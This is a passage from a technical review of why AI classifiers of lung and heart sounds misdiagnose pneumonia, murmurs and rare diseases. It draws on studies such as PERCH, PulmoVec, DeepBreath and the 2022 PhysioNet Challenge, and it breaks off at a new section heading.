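Doctors use more than the presence of a sound to diagnose a disease. *Clinical utility of chest auscultation in common pulmonary diseases* (1994) compared four groups of 20 patients, with fibrosis, COPD, heart failure or pneumonia, and found that the timing, character and location of their sounds helped to tell the groups apart.

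Location may be especially useful when the crackles are alike. Flietstra and colleagues show one typical patient with each of three diseases. The crackles were spread evenly through the lungs in fibrosis, concentrated towards the bottom in heart failure, and confined to the lower left lung in pneumonia, where the X-ray also showed the infection.

Murphy and colleagues recorded 100 patients with pneumonia. Only 34 had abnormal sounds solely in the same place as the X-ray finding. Another 47 had them both there and elsewhere, 10 had them only elsewhere, and 9 had none. A model that receives one recording at a time cannot use the pattern of sounds across the chest.

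A patient's history mostly changes the odds of disease before anyone listens to the chest. Murphy and colleagues note that a doctor would easily have recognised their nine false alarms, because those people had come for a routine check-up, while the pneumonia patients were acutely ill. Age can also change the likelihood ratio. Nobody under 60 in the check-up group had crackles, so a crackle is stronger evidence of disease in a younger person than in an older one.

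### Crackles and X-rays in children

*Digital auscultation in PERCH* (McCollum, Park and colleagues, 2020) tested how well lung sounds predict X-ray findings among children who were already ill. PERCH was a study of childhood pneumonia in Africa and Asia. The children were under five and in hospital with "clinical pneumonia", which the World Health Organization defined by signs such as a cough with the lower chest drawing inwards. Doctors classified recordings of the children's lung sounds, and a separate panel read the X-rays without knowing what the recordings contained.

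Of the 742 children with usable recordings, 38 percent had neither crackles nor wheezes. The counts below cover the children whose X-rays showed either definite pneumonia or nothing abnormal. The likelihood ratios are calculated from these counts.

| Recording | X-ray pneumonia (169 children) | Normal X-ray (323 children) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crackles only | 34 (20%) | 26 (8%) | 2.5 |
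| Crackles and wheezes | 46 (27%) | 94 (29%) | 0.9 |
| Wheezes only | 24 (14%) | 89 (28%) | 0.5 |
| Neither | 65 (38%) | 114 (35%) | 1.1 |

Crackles without wheezes made pneumonia more likely, but crackles with wheezes barely changed the odds. If a program reported only whether it had found crackles, the ratio would be about 1.3.

Even the ratio of 2.5 is uncertain, because the mix of sounds and X-ray findings varied greatly between countries. McCollum and colleagues therefore adjusted for age, sex and study site. Among children without danger signs such as convulsions, the odds of X-ray pneumonia were 2.13 times as high in those with crackles alone as in those with normal recordings. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.91 to 4.96, so the data are compatible with both no association and a strong one.

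Wheezing alone clearly lowered the odds in these children, to 0.35 times those of children with normal recordings. It had no clear effect among the children with danger signs, so what wheezing indicates seems to depend on how ill the child is.

X-rays are an imperfect standard too. Changes can appear on an X-ray after symptoms begin, and the WHO's definition of X-ray pneumonia is deliberately strict. Some of the 323 children with normal X-rays may have had pneumonia, which would make the sounds look less informative than they are.

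### PulmoVec

Most software for children's lung sounds does not attempt a diagnosis. The review *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis* found 29 studies that classified sounds and 12 that aimed to diagnose a disease or assess its prognosis or severity. Akbasli and Serin's system, PulmoVec, did both on the same children, so it is a good test of the overlap argument.

Physicians had marked where each of the 19,693 sound events began and ended. Akbasli and Serin cut out each event, centred it in a two-second clip and removed most of the sound outside 100 to 1,800 Hz. They then ran the clip through HeAR, a large network already trained on health-related audio. They kept HeAR's weights fixed and trained only small added layers, which made up 1.4 percent of the model's weights.

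Akbasli and Serin trained three networks, one to flag abnormal sounds, one to name the type of sound and one to predict the disease group. Another model combined their outputs with the child's age and sex and where on the chest the sound was recorded. They divided the children into five groups and tested each group with models trained on the other four. A typical child contributed 18 events, so without this separation a model could succeed by recognising a child from its training data.

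To find out what the sound contributed, they also trained versions of the second model on less information. The table gives the AUC of each:

| Information used | Abnormal or normal | Type of sound | Disease group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the event only | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Age, sex and place on the chest only | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Outputs of the three sound networks | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
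| Everything except length | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.58 |

Sound made a large difference to the first two tasks, but it did not predict the disease group significantly better than the length of the event did. By a standard measure, age and sex accounted for 56 percent of the inputs' influence on the full model's disease predictions, compared with 3 percent for flagging abnormal sounds.

The full model's accuracy on disease groups was 44 percent, compared with 62 percent from always answering "pneumonia". This was partly because the training method gave extra weight to the rarer groups. Without the extra weight, accuracy rose to 60 percent, still slightly below 62 percent. Akbasli and Serin then tried models that summarised all of a child's events. These answered "pneumonia" for most children and were right 59 to 60 percent of the time, almost exactly the share of children who had pneumonia. Given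 the overlap argument, this is the expected result for a model that learns little from the sound.

The sound carried some information. The full model's AUC was 0.07 higher than that of age, sex and place on the chest alone, a gap too large to be chance. But an AUC of 0.58 is far too low to guide treatment.

PulmoVec was less sensitive to abnormal sounds in older children, as the first section described, and in longer events. Its sensitivity fell from 89 percent for the shortest third of events to 53 percent for the longest, and it detected only 27 percent of long crackles. Specificity rose from 87 to 98 percent, so the model was more likely to label short events abnormal. This was partly due to the choice of threshold, but adjusting the threshold for long events raised sensitivity only to 68 percent.

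Its probabilities were also poorly calibrated, meaning they did not closely match how often it was right. Training gave extra weight to abnormal events, so the second model overstated their probability. According to the published correction, a stated probability of 50 percent corresponds to a real probability of about 27 percent.

### Two explanations for the failure

Akbasli and Serin offer two explanations for the poor disease predictions, and say their study cannot distinguish between them. The clinical explanation is that the recording lacks much of the information the diagnosis depends on. Doctors diagnose pneumonia from the history, fever, breathing rate, oxygen level and often an X-ray, and no single examination establishes it reliably in children.

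The other explanation is that the task was badly set up. Each event was labelled with the diagnosis for its whole recording, so a normal-sounding breath from a child with pneumonia was labelled "pneumonia". The "normal or other" group mixed 71 healthy children with 48 who had conditions ranging from colds to bleeding in the lungs. For 27 children, the source files disagreed about the diagnosis.

The later models partly address the second explanation, because they gave each child one label. They did little better, with an AUC of about 0.65 at best, even for telling children with pneumonia from healthy children. But these models received summaries of PulmoVec's outputs instead of the original sound, and the summaries could have left out useful detail.

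Of the 736 children, 665 had a diagnosis but only 241 had any abnormal event. So at least 424 of the children with a diagnosis, or nearly two thirds, had no abnormal sound in the recordings analysed, and a list of their crackles and wheezes would have been empty whatever the disease.

### Predicting a diagnosis from the whole patient

*DeepBreath* (Heitmann, Glangetas and colleagues, 2023) avoided some of these problems by combining recordings from eight places on the chest into one prediction per patient. The 572 patients were all under 16. About 29 percent had no respiratory symptoms, and the rest had pneumonia, a wheezing disorder (asthma or obstructive bronchitis) or bronchiolitis. The researchers trained the system on patients from Switzerland and Brazil, and tested it on other patients from those two countries and on patients from Senegal, Cameroon and Morocco.

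For comparison, they trained a simple model on age and breathing rate alone. The table gives the AUC for separating each group from all the other children:

| Task | DeepBreath, training countries | Age and breathing rate | DeepBreath, new countries | Age and breathing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy or ill | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Pneumonia | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| Wheezing disorder | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
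| Bronchiolitis | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

Pneumonia was the hardest disease to identify in the training countries and tied for hardest in the new ones. In the new countries, DeepBreath detected 47 percent of pneumonia cases with a specificity of 84 percent, so a positive result multiplied the odds of pneumonia by 2.9, the same as a crackle in the earlier example. As in that example, the comparison group included healthy people.

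The high AUC for bronchiolitis does not show that DeepBreath detected sounds specific to the disease. These patients were much younger than the others, and age and breathing rate identified them slightly better than DeepBreath did. DeepBreath could have used the same clues, because a recording contains the breathing rate and perhaps signs of a small chest.

The diagnoses also depended partly on the sounds. A paediatrician made each one after listening to the child, and could diagnose pneumonia from audible crackles when no X-ray was available. A model could therefore score well partly by detecting the same crackles. Heitmann and colleagues' model did much better on pneumonia than PulmoVec, which gives some support to the idea that task setup matters. But the healthy children and the partly circular labels also made its task easier.

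### X-ray labels against clinicians' diagnoses

The care-home study used a label that did not depend on listening. Rasmussen and colleagues recorded sounds at six places on the front of the chest in 185 residents with respiratory symptoms and fever. Clinicians diagnosed pneumonia in 73 residents, using the examination, laboratory tests and the X-ray. A radiologist separately found signs of pneumonia on the X-rays of 77. The researchers trained the same kind of network on each set of labels and tested it on patients who were not in the training data.

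They compared the results by F1, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value (PPV):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{sensitivity} \times \text{PPV}}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{PPV}}$$

| Labels | F1 | Accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "no pneumonia" | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray | 0.729 | 78% | 58% | 0.77 |
| Clinicians' diagnosis | 0.637 | 71% | 61% | 0.72 |

Rasmussen and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in the clinicians' diagnoses. Pneumonia in very old people often causes confusion or weakness instead of a cough, so doctors can easily misjudge it. But the researchers apparently scored each network against the kind of label used to train it. The result therefore shows that lung sounds predict X-ray findings better than they predict clinicians' opinions, but it doesn't show which network was better at finding pneumonia.

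The clinicians may also have used information that the sound did not contain. When the researchers gave the network each patient's symptoms, oxygen level and breathing rate, the AUC for clinicians' diagnoses rose from 0.72 to 0.73. The small gain counts somewhat against this explanation, although the network still did not have laboratory tests or the X-ray itself.

The gap in F1 is also not much larger than the standard deviation between test groups, which was 0.07 to 0.09. All the patients came from one care home, and a change in the stethoscope's signal processing partway through the study altered the recordings.

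Still, this is the most encouraging of the pneumonia results, because every patient was ill and the labels came from X-rays. The network relied mainly on rhonchi and then on crackles, partly because the researchers removed all sound above 500 Hz, which included most of the energy of fine crackles. The reliance on rhonchi also fits the patients, since thick sputum can cause rhonchi, and 73 percent of those diagnosed with pneumonia had thick sputum, compared with 46 percent of the others.

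### Patterns that people cannot hear

The overlap argument may apply only to the sounds that people have names for. Two diseases might both produce "crackles" and still differ in some detail that a network can measure. Heitmann and colleagues trained DeepBreath directly on diagnoses to avoid building the limits of human hearing into the model.

Flietstra and colleagues' software distinguished patients with fibrosis from those with pneumonia with a sensitivity of 82 percent and a specificity of 88 percent. An ordinary stethoscope cannot measure some of the features it used, such as how far each crackle spread across the chest. The evidence is limited because there were only 39 fibrosis patients, and they were outpatients, while the pneumonia patients were in hospital.

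The same measurements are much less promising for heart failure and pneumonia. If pitch follows a bell curve in each group, the AUC for telling two groups apart by pitch alone depends on their averages $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$:

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The published figures give about 0.89 for fibrosis against pneumonia, but only 0.58 for heart failure against pneumonia. Other features could do better, and the study reports no attempt to separate heart failure from pneumonia.

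A convincing test would use patients with the same complaint, such as breathlessness, whose recordings all contain crackles. Doctors would diagnose them without using the sound, for instance with an ultrasound scan of the heart for heart failure and a chest scan for pneumonia or fibrosis. The model would then have to tell the diseases apart in new patients, at hospitals and with stethoscopes not used in its training.

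The network would also have to beat two simpler models. One would use the patient's age, symptoms, breathing rate and oxygen level, to show whether the recording adds anything to what the doctor already knows. The other would use an expert's description of the audible sounds, including their number, timing and location. Only an improvement over the second would show that the network had found something people cannot hear. Akbasli and Serin call for a study of the first kind, in several hospitals, that records oxygen levels, breathing rates, fever and X-rays alongside the sounds.

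## Why heart murmurs are missed or mistaken

The heart makes its sounds in a fixed order, so a murmur's timing within the beat is a strong clue to its cause. But timing can't distinguish conditions whose murmurs occur at the same point in the beat, and a program that labels the first heart sound as the second will get the timing wrong. Timing also can't help detect heart disease that makes no audible sound.

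### Heart sounds that resemble each other

Doctors call a murmur innocent if it comes from a healthy heart, as many children's murmurs do, and structural if it comes from a heart defect. The table lists the main sounds that software can confuse.

| Sounds | What they share | What separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent murmur, diseased-valve murmur | Both can occur in systole | Innocent murmurs are usually soft and short |
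| Narrowed aortic valve, leaking mitral valve | Murmur in systole | Aortic: swells and fades, loudest at the upper right of the breastbone, spreads to the neck. Mitral: steadier, loudest at the heart's lower tip, spreads to the left armpit |
| Split second sound, third heart sound | An extra sound soon after the second | Split: a very short gap that changes with breathing. Third sound: later and lower-pitched |
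| Murmur, breath noise | The same frequencies | A murmur follows the heartbeat, breath noise the breathing |

Doctors grade the loudness of murmurs from 1 to 6 on the Levine scale. Murmurs of grade 3 or above are more likely to come from a heart defect, according to Elola, Aramendi and colleagues (2022) in *Beyond Heart Murmur Detection*, but a softer one may be innocent or an early sign of disease. Most innocent murmurs fade when the patient stands up, while Oliveira and colleagues note that the murmur from an inherited thickening of the heart muscle grows louder. A single recording of a child lying down cannot show this difference.

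Eko Health, which makes digital stethoscopes, offers a model for telling structural murmurs from innocent ones. *Improving Heart Valve Disease Detection* (Hodson, 2026), which draws on interviews with the company's medical staff, reports that the model can reduce unnecessary follow-ups.

A narrowed aortic valve and a leaking mitral valve are easiest to tell apart by listening in several places, but software that judges each recording alone has to rely on the murmur's shape and pitch. *A deep neural network using audio files for detection of aortic stenosis* (Voigt, Boeckmann and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that found 90 percent of cases of aortic narrowing in a test on 40 patients. About a fifth of the patients in each group, with and without aortic narrowing, had a substantial mitral leak, which made the task harder than picking out healthy hearts. But if the test group had the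 same mix, only about eight of the 40 had a leak, too few to show how often the network confuses the two conditions.

Mitral leaks are also easy to confuse with mitral valve prolapse, in which the valve bulges backwards, because a prolapsed valve often leaks. Prolapse typically causes a click, and any murmur comes late in systole. In *Heart Sound Classification for Early Detection of Cardiovascular Diseases Using XGBoost*, Karthikeya, Rohith and colleagues (2026) tested four models on short clips of normal hearts and four valve diseases. One of the weaker models was 94 percent accurate overall, but about one in five of its "mitral leak" answers was wrong. Its main difficulty was telling leaks from prolapse.

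The second heart sound has two parts, one from the aortic valve and one from the pulmonary valve. Breathing in brings more blood back to the heart, which makes the pulmonary valve close later and separates the two parts by a few hundredths of a second. In patients with a hole between the heart's upper chambers, the gap is wide and stays the same throughout the breath. A spectrogram can blur this sign. With 50 ms windows, two parts 40 ms apart fall largely into the same windows and can look like one longer sound.

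Breath noise and murmurs share frequencies, so repetition distinguishes them better than filtering does. At 100 heartbeats and 25 breaths per minute, a 3-second clip contains five beats but little more than one breath. A murmur should appear in all five beats, whereas the sound of breathing in might cover two. A program that judges each beat separately cannot make this comparison. Holding the breath removes the noise, but small children often can't do it on request.

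### Finding the first and second heart sounds

Many programs begin with segmentation, which means locating the first and second heart sounds. Yuenyong, Nishihara and colleagues (2011), in *A framework for automatic heart sound analysis without segmentation*, describe the traditional procedure:

1. Trace how the loudness of the recording rises and falls.
2. Treat each peak above a threshold as a heart sound.
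3. Take three peaks in a row and compare the two gaps. Systole is normally shorter than diastole, so the peak before the shorter gap is the first heart sound.
4. Label all the other peaks by alternating between first and second.

Suppose a heart beats 75 times a minute, with 300 ms from the first sound to the second and 500 ms from the second to the next beat. The procedure labels both sounds correctly. Now suppose the heart also makes a third sound, 150 ms after the second. The first three peaks are then 300 and 150 ms apart, so the program takes the 150 ms gap for systole:

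| Time | Actual sound | Program's label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | First | Second |
| 300 ms | Second | First |
| 450 ms | Third | Second |
| 800 ms | First | First |
| 1,100 ms | Second | Second |
| 1,250 ms | Third | First |
| 1,600 ms | First | Second |
| 1,900 ms | Second | First |

The program treats the first systole, from 0 to 300 ms, as diastole. It labels the next beat correctly and the one after that incorrectly. A murmur that fills every systole would therefore seem to alternate between systole and diastole.

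A single missed or extra peak can be worse, because it swaps all the later systole and diastole labels. The systolic murmur of a narrowed aortic valve then looks like a diastolic murmur, which would suggest a leaking aortic valve or a narrowed mitral valve.

Murmurs make programs more likely to misidentify the first and second heart sounds. A loud murmur can overlap these sounds in time and frequency, and severe disease can weaken either sound until it has no distinct peak. Lowering the peak-detection threshold recovers faint heart sounds but also adds false peaks. When two peaks are too close together, programs often delete the smaller one, but that may be the real heart sound, depending on where the stethoscope sits and how hard the user presses it.

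A fast heartbeat makes it harder to tell systole from diastole by length, because diastole shortens until the two are about equally long. This is a particular problem in children, whose hearts beat faster than adults'.

Yuenyong and colleagues avoided having to label the heart sounds. Their program shifts the recording's loudness curve against a copy of itself until the beats line up, which gives the length of one beat. It then cuts out five beats and classifies them as healthy or diseased. Its performance score fell only from 0.92 to 0.90 when they added noise. But the program doesn't identify which part of the beat is systole, so it cannot report a murmur's timing.

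### The Cambridge method

Older segmentation programs are designed for healthy heartbeats. *A recurrent neural network and parallel hidden Markov model algorithm* (McDonald, Gales and Agarwal, 2023) describes a University of Cambridge system that also locates murmurs. It converts the recording into a spectrogram and rescales each frequency band, since murmurs are usually much fainter than the heart sounds. A neural network then processes the spectrogram forwards and backwards, so it can use the timing of earlier and later sounds to estimate the probability of five states at each moment: first sound, systole, second sound, diastole and murmur.

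Picking the likeliest state at each moment would produce many false murmurs, and sometimes an impossible order, such as systole straight after the second sound. The system therefore searches for the best sequence in which the states follow the proper order and last a plausible time. It runs this search four times under different assumptions: no murmur, a murmur throughout systole, a murmur only in early systole, and a murmur only in mid-systole. It then calculates a confidence for each result, where $q_t$ is the state assigned at moment $t$ and $T$ is the number of moments:

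$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} P(q_t)$$

The system reports the result with the highest confidence. Suppose systole takes up a quarter of the recording, and during it the network gives "murmur" a probability of 0.7 and "systole" 0.2. For the rest of the recording, it gives the correct state 0.9. The search with no murmur has a confidence of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2, or about 0.73, and the search with a murmur throughout systole has 0.85, so the system reports a murmur.

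The Cambridge group also changed how the system estimates heart rate, which it uses to predict how long each state should last. The estimate now comes from the network's output instead of the raw loudness, so brief noises affect it less. They also raised the upper limit on heart rate, because about 20 percent of the CirCor data exceeds the older method's limit of 120 beats per minute.

None of the four searches allows for a murmur in diastole. This has little effect on the system's performance on CirCor, because only five patients in the training data had one, but the system cannot correctly locate the murmur of a leaking aortic valve or a narrowed mitral valve.

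The Cambridge system tied for second in murmur detection at the 2022 PhysioNet Challenge and came first in predicting clinical outcomes. Its results held up well on new patients, while many larger networks did much worse on them than in training. The entries differed in many ways, so the ranking does not show how much the four searches contributed.

### The 2022 PhysioNet Challenge

The Challenge used 5,272 of the CirCor recordings. The collection's 1,568 patients include 116 people counted twice because they attended both screening campaigns. The organisers released 60 percent of the data for training and kept the rest hidden. They ran each team's final program only once on the main hidden test set. 87 teams submitted 779 programs, and 40 teams made the final ranking for murmur detection.

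Reyna and colleagues scored that task by a weighted accuracy. A patient with a murmur counted five times as much as a patient without one, and a patient whose recordings were too unclear to judge counted three times as much. If $n$ is the number of patients in each group and $c$ is the number labelled correctly, the score is

$$\frac{5c_{\text{present}} + 3c_{\text{unknown}} + c_{\text{absent}}}{5n_{\text{present}} + 3n_{\text{unknown}} + n_{\text{absent}}}$$

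On the public training data, labelling every patient "present" would score 0.50, and labelling every patient "absent" would score 0.39. The winning team, HearHeart, scored 0.780 on the hidden test set, while the Cambridge group and HearTech+ each scored 0.776.

These weights favour false alarms over missed murmurs. When McDonald and colleagues tested their system on parts of the public data held out of training, it detected 92.7 percent of the 179 patients with murmurs. But only 55 percent of the patients it flagged, about 166 out of 300, had one.

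The weights can also hide an increase in false alarms. Ladislaus, Olatunji and Buol (2026), in *The Vote Hides the Failure*, rebuilt another Challenge entry and trained it further on noisy recordings. On test recordings with a few artificial clicks, the program cleared 77 percent of murmur-free patients before the extra training and 63 percent after it. Ordinary accuracy fell by 8.3 points, but the weighted score fell by only 0.7.

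### Detecting a murmur and finding an abnormal heart

The other task was to predict each patient's clinical outcome from the recordings and basic details such as age. An outcome counted as abnormal if doctors referred the patient for follow-up or treatment after a full examination, which included a heart ultrasound where appropriate.

The organisers ranked these entries by estimated cost per patient. Running the program cost $10, treating a sick patient $10,000, and missing or delaying treatment $50,000. Under the Challenge's rules, an expert examination cost about $1,000 per referred patient if the program referred half of all patients, and $10,000 if it referred everyone.

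The Cambridge entry had the lowest cost, $11,144. Across all ranked entries, average accuracy fell from 0.72 for murmurs to 0.54 for outcomes, even though the outcome task had only two possible answers and the murmur task had three. The scoring rule may explain part of this drop. About half of the test patients had an abnormal outcome, so a program that referred nearly everyone to avoid the $50,000 penalty would be right only about half the time. But many entries also did badly on cost. About half of the teams had higher costs than the $13,168 that McDonald and colleagues calculate for referring 80 percent of patients at random.

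A more basic reason is that many of the abnormal hearts had no audible murmur. McDonald and colleagues found that the expert's murmur labels identified only 42 percent of the patients with abnormal outcomes, even when every unclear case was counted as a referral. A program that matched the expert perfectly would therefore miss the other 58 percent.

By the Challenge's measure, relying on the expert's labels would cost $16,083 per patient on the training data, while the best random referral would cost $12,579. Random referral costs less only because it sends most patients to an expert and so incurs the $50,000 penalty less often. Murmurs still have some value as evidence, because the labels gave few false alarms.

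Some of the abnormal outcomes probably had little to do with heart sounds. Oliveira and colleagues list 93 check-ups after heart surgery and 89 disturbances of heart rate, rhythm or electrical conduction among the reasons for attending the screenings. A patient in either group may need follow-up without having a murmur.

The Cambridge group's outcome model combined its murmur scores with the patient's age, pregnancy status and number of recordings. McDonald and colleagues say the model mainly made the system more sensitive but less specific. That suits the Challenge's cost-based scoring, but the extra false positives could overwhelm heart clinics if a health service used the system for mass screening.

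### Errors by loudness and recording site

Elola and colleagues trained a system to sort CirCor patients into those with no murmur, a soft murmur (grade 1 or 2) or a loud one. These counts follow from the results they report:

| Actual murmur | Labelled "none" | Labelled "soft" | Labelled "loud" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (802 patients) | 727 | 75 | 0 |
| Soft (153) | 23 | 116 | 14 |
| Loud (52) | 1 | 3 | 48 |

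The system missed 15 percent of soft murmurs entirely but only one of the 52 loud ones, and that patient's recordings were noisy. Whenever it reported a murmur in a patient who had none, it labelled the murmur "soft". Elola and colleagues found that the loudness of systole overlaps considerably between patients with soft murmurs and patients with none. The labelling rules also put anyone with a murmur and a missing recording site in the "soft" group, so some patients in that group may have had loud murmurs.

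The Cambridge system did worse on faint murmurs too, detecting 87.5 percent of grade 1 murmurs and all of those in grades 2 and 3. Elola and colleagues also cite a system by Chorba and colleagues whose sensitivity rose from 76.3 to 90.0 percent when the researchers left out grade 1 murmurs. Two systems can therefore have very different sensitivities just because one test included a larger share of faint murmurs.

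In *Towards Automatic Heart Murmur Characterization from Multi-spot Phonocardiograms*, Nogueira, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained separate models to classify murmurs by timing, shape, pitch, loudness and quality (harsh or blowing). They tested the models on 735 CirCor patients, about 110 of whom had murmurs. The best timing model labelled 20 murmurs "normal", and the best loudness model 11. None of the best models for the five tasks mistook one type of murmur for another.

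That last result is surprisingly good. In an earlier study of 164 CirCor patients, which Nogueira and colleagues cite, a network was only 73.6 percent accurate at telling harsh murmurs from blowing ones. Nogueira and colleagues also chose their models' settings partly by hand, comparing results on this one dataset, which may have made their figures too optimistic. Unlike the other systems, theirs detected soft and loud murmurs equally often, 90 percent of the time. A single network that estimated all five features at once did worse, with an average sensitivity of 73 to 79 percent depending on the feature.

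The recording site seems to matter less than loudness. *Algorithm for predicting valvular heart disease from heart sounds* reports results for murmurs of grade 2 or above at four places on the chest, in people not selected for heart problems. Sensitivity ranged from 81 to 90 percent across the sites, but the uncertainty in these figures could explain the differences. Specificity was 92 percent at one site and about 96 percent at the other three, so that site produced roughly twice as many false alarms as each of the others.

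How a program combines results from different sites has a larger effect. Many programs report a murmur if they detect one at any site, since a murmur may be audible at only one. But each extra recording adds a chance of a false alarm. Elola and colleagues' system correctly classified 95.0 percent of recordings without a murmur, but only 90.7 percent of patients without one. If its errors at different sites were independent, it would correctly classify only about 81 percent of murmur-free patients with four recordings.

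Ladislaus and colleagues compared the any-site rule with a majority vote in the entry they rebuilt. The any-site rule raised the share of murmurs detected by 31 percentage points but lowered the share of unclear cases recognised by 19 points.

### Heart disease that makes little or no sound

A damaged valve produces a murmur only if it makes the blood flow turbulent enough for the sound to reach the chest wall. A thick chest wall weakens the sound further. If the sound never rises above the background noise, no classifier can find the disease in the recording.

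A faint murmur does not always mean mild disease. Oliveira and colleagues note that a small hole between the heart's lower chambers can cause a louder murmur than a large one, although the large hole causes more symptoms. A program that used loudness to measure severity would rank these patients in the wrong order.

The study of unselected people also tested its murmur detector against actual valve disease:

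| Valve disease | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowed aortic valve (grade 1 or above) | 0.98 | 91% | 94% |
| Narrowed mitral valve (grade 1 or above) | 0.92 | 83% | 86% |
| Leaking aortic valve (grade 3 or above) | 0.63 | 55% | 65% |
| Leaking mitral valve (grade 3 or above) | 0.55 | 56% | 51% |

The detector was excellent at identifying narrowed aortic valves but barely better than guessing at identifying leaking mitral valves. It detected murmurs well, so the poor results for leaks suggest that many of the leaks produced no clear murmur. Its sensitivity for narrowed mitral valves is uncertain by 23 percentage points either way.

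A network trained directly on diagnoses might do better. McDonald and colleagues suggest that some abnormal hearts may make sounds that people cannot hear but software could detect. But they recommend focusing on diseases known to produce abnormal sounds, and combining sound with other tests such as an electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity.

An ECG can show a rhythm disturbance or signs of strain on the heart muscle even when the heart sounds normal. Some companies, including Eko with its CORE 500, therefore build ECG sensors into their stethoscopes. Other systems don't use sound. Xi (2026), in *An artificial intelligence model demonstrates the potential for improving the efficiency*, describes a model that uses health records and ECGs to select and screen patients for structural heart disease.

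An ECG recorded at the same time as the sound also helps with segmentation. Its tallest spike comes just before the first heart sound, so a program can find the start of systole without comparing the gaps between heart sounds, even if a murmur hides the first one. But an ECG does not show blood flowing through a valve, so doctors still need an ultrasound scan to see a leak directly.

### New hospitals and new devices

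Apart from trials of commercial stethoscopes, little recent evidence shows how murmur classifiers perform at hospitals or on devices absent from their training data. Three 2026 studies, led by Nogueira, Ladislaus and Karthikeya, all tested models on the same collections used to train them. Karthikeya and colleagues reported 99 percent accuracy for their best model, but its data came from one collection of 1,000 clips, recorded under controlled conditions with an electronic stethoscope. They warn that background noise and different sensors could reduce its accuracy.

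*Congenital Heart Disease Classification Using Phonocardiograms* (2025) comes closer to testing a model in a new place. It describes a model trained on Challenge recordings and then adapted using data from patients in Bangladesh. In other Bangladeshi patients, the model detected 92.7 percent of congenital heart disease cases, with a specificity of 96.3 percent. These results do not show how well it would have worked without local training data.

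*Instant Preliminary Cardiac Analysis from Smartphone Auscultation* (2026) describes a murmur-detection model that had achieved leading results on PhysioNet data. Its developers collected phone recordings of dogs' hearts, but microphone placement and background noise varied too much for them to properly measure how well the model detected murmurs.

*A machine‐learning algorithm to grade heart murmurs* (2024) measured the effect of moving a model to new patients, in this case from people to dogs. A network trained on human heart sounds detected dogs' murmurs with an AUC of 0.870, which rose to 0.926 after further training on dogs. Dogs differ from people far more than one hospital's patients differ from another's, so retraining a model for a new hospital may not produce the same gain.

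## Why rare diseases are misclassified

Most recordings in the ICBHI lung collection come from people with the same disease. *Development of an Electronic Stethoscope and a Classification Algorithm for Cardiopulmonary Sounds* (Wu, Han and colleagues, 2022) gives the number of recordings for each diagnosis. The patient numbers below come from *Early Diagnosis of Pneumonia and Chronic Obstructive Pulmonary Disease*.

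| Diagnosis | Recordings | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| COPD | 793 | 64 |
| Pneumonia | 37 | 6 |
| Healthy | 35 | 26 |
| Upper respiratory infection | 23 | 14 |
| Bronchiectasis | 16 | 7 |
| Bronchiolitis | 13 | 6 |
| Lower respiratory infection | 2 | 2 |
| Asthma | 1 | 1 |

A program that labelled every recording "COPD" would be right for 86.2 percent of them. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on each class, would be only 12.5 percent, because it would misclassify every recording from the other seven classes.

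A disease that is rare in this table can be common in the world. The ICBHI researchers happened to record only one patient with asthma, but about 12 percent of the hospital patients Kim and colleagues recorded in 2021 had it.

Software can misclassify a rare disease because it has few recordings to learn from, because those recordings come from very few patients, or because the disease is not on its list of possible answers. Most remedies that developers use address only the shortage of recordings.

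### How a common disease gets a head start

Training adjusts a network to reduce its average error, usually the cross-entropy loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_{y_i}(x_i)$$

Here $p_{y_i}(x_i)$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class of recording $i$, and $N$ is the number of recordings. If $n_k$ of them belong to class $k$, and $L_k$ is the average loss within that class, the same formula becomes

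$$L = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N} L_k$$

In ICBHI, COPD has a weight of 0.862 in the loss and bronchiolitis 0.014, so an improvement on COPD reduces the loss 61 times as much as an equal improvement on bronchiolitis.

The network can also remove most of its loss without using the sound. If it gives all eight classes the same probability, its loss is $\log 8$, or 2.08. If it instead predicts each class's frequency in the collection for every recording, the loss falls to 0.63.

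These frequencies remain in the scores after training. By Bayes' rule, the score of a well-trained network is approximately

$$z_k(x) \approx \log P(x \mid k) + \log \frac{n_k}{N} + c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for every class. The first term measures how typical the recording is of disease $k$, and the second how common the disease is in the training data. COPD has almost 50 times as many recordings as bronchiectasis, so it starts with an advantage of $\log 50$, or 3.9. Considering only these two diseases, the network's answer depends on how much better the recording fits bronchiectasis:

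| How much likelier the recording is under bronchiectasis | Probability of bronchiectasis |
|---|---|
| Equally likely | 2% |
| 10 times | 17% |
| 50 times | 50% |
| 200 times | 80% |

An ambiguous recording goes to COPD, and so does one that fits bronchiectasis ten times better.

This imbalance can make a network miss a rare disease even when it can distinguish it from a common one. Suppose a measurement of the sound follows a bell curve in each disease, and the two averages are two standard deviations apart. With equal numbers of patients, the best threshold is halfway between the averages, and the network recognises 84 percent of each group. With 50 common cases for every rare one, the threshold that gives the highest accuracy moves almost two standard deviations towards the rare disease, and the network recognises 99.8 percent of the common cases but only 17 percent of the rare ones.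 Its overall accuracy is 98.2 percent, barely above the 98.0 percent it would get by always naming the common disease.

If patients at the clinic also arrive in a ratio of 50 to 1, these answers give the fewest errors. They become a problem when the clinic sees a different mix of patients, as a children's ward would, or when missing the rare disease does much more harm than a false alarm.

### Few patients behind the recordings

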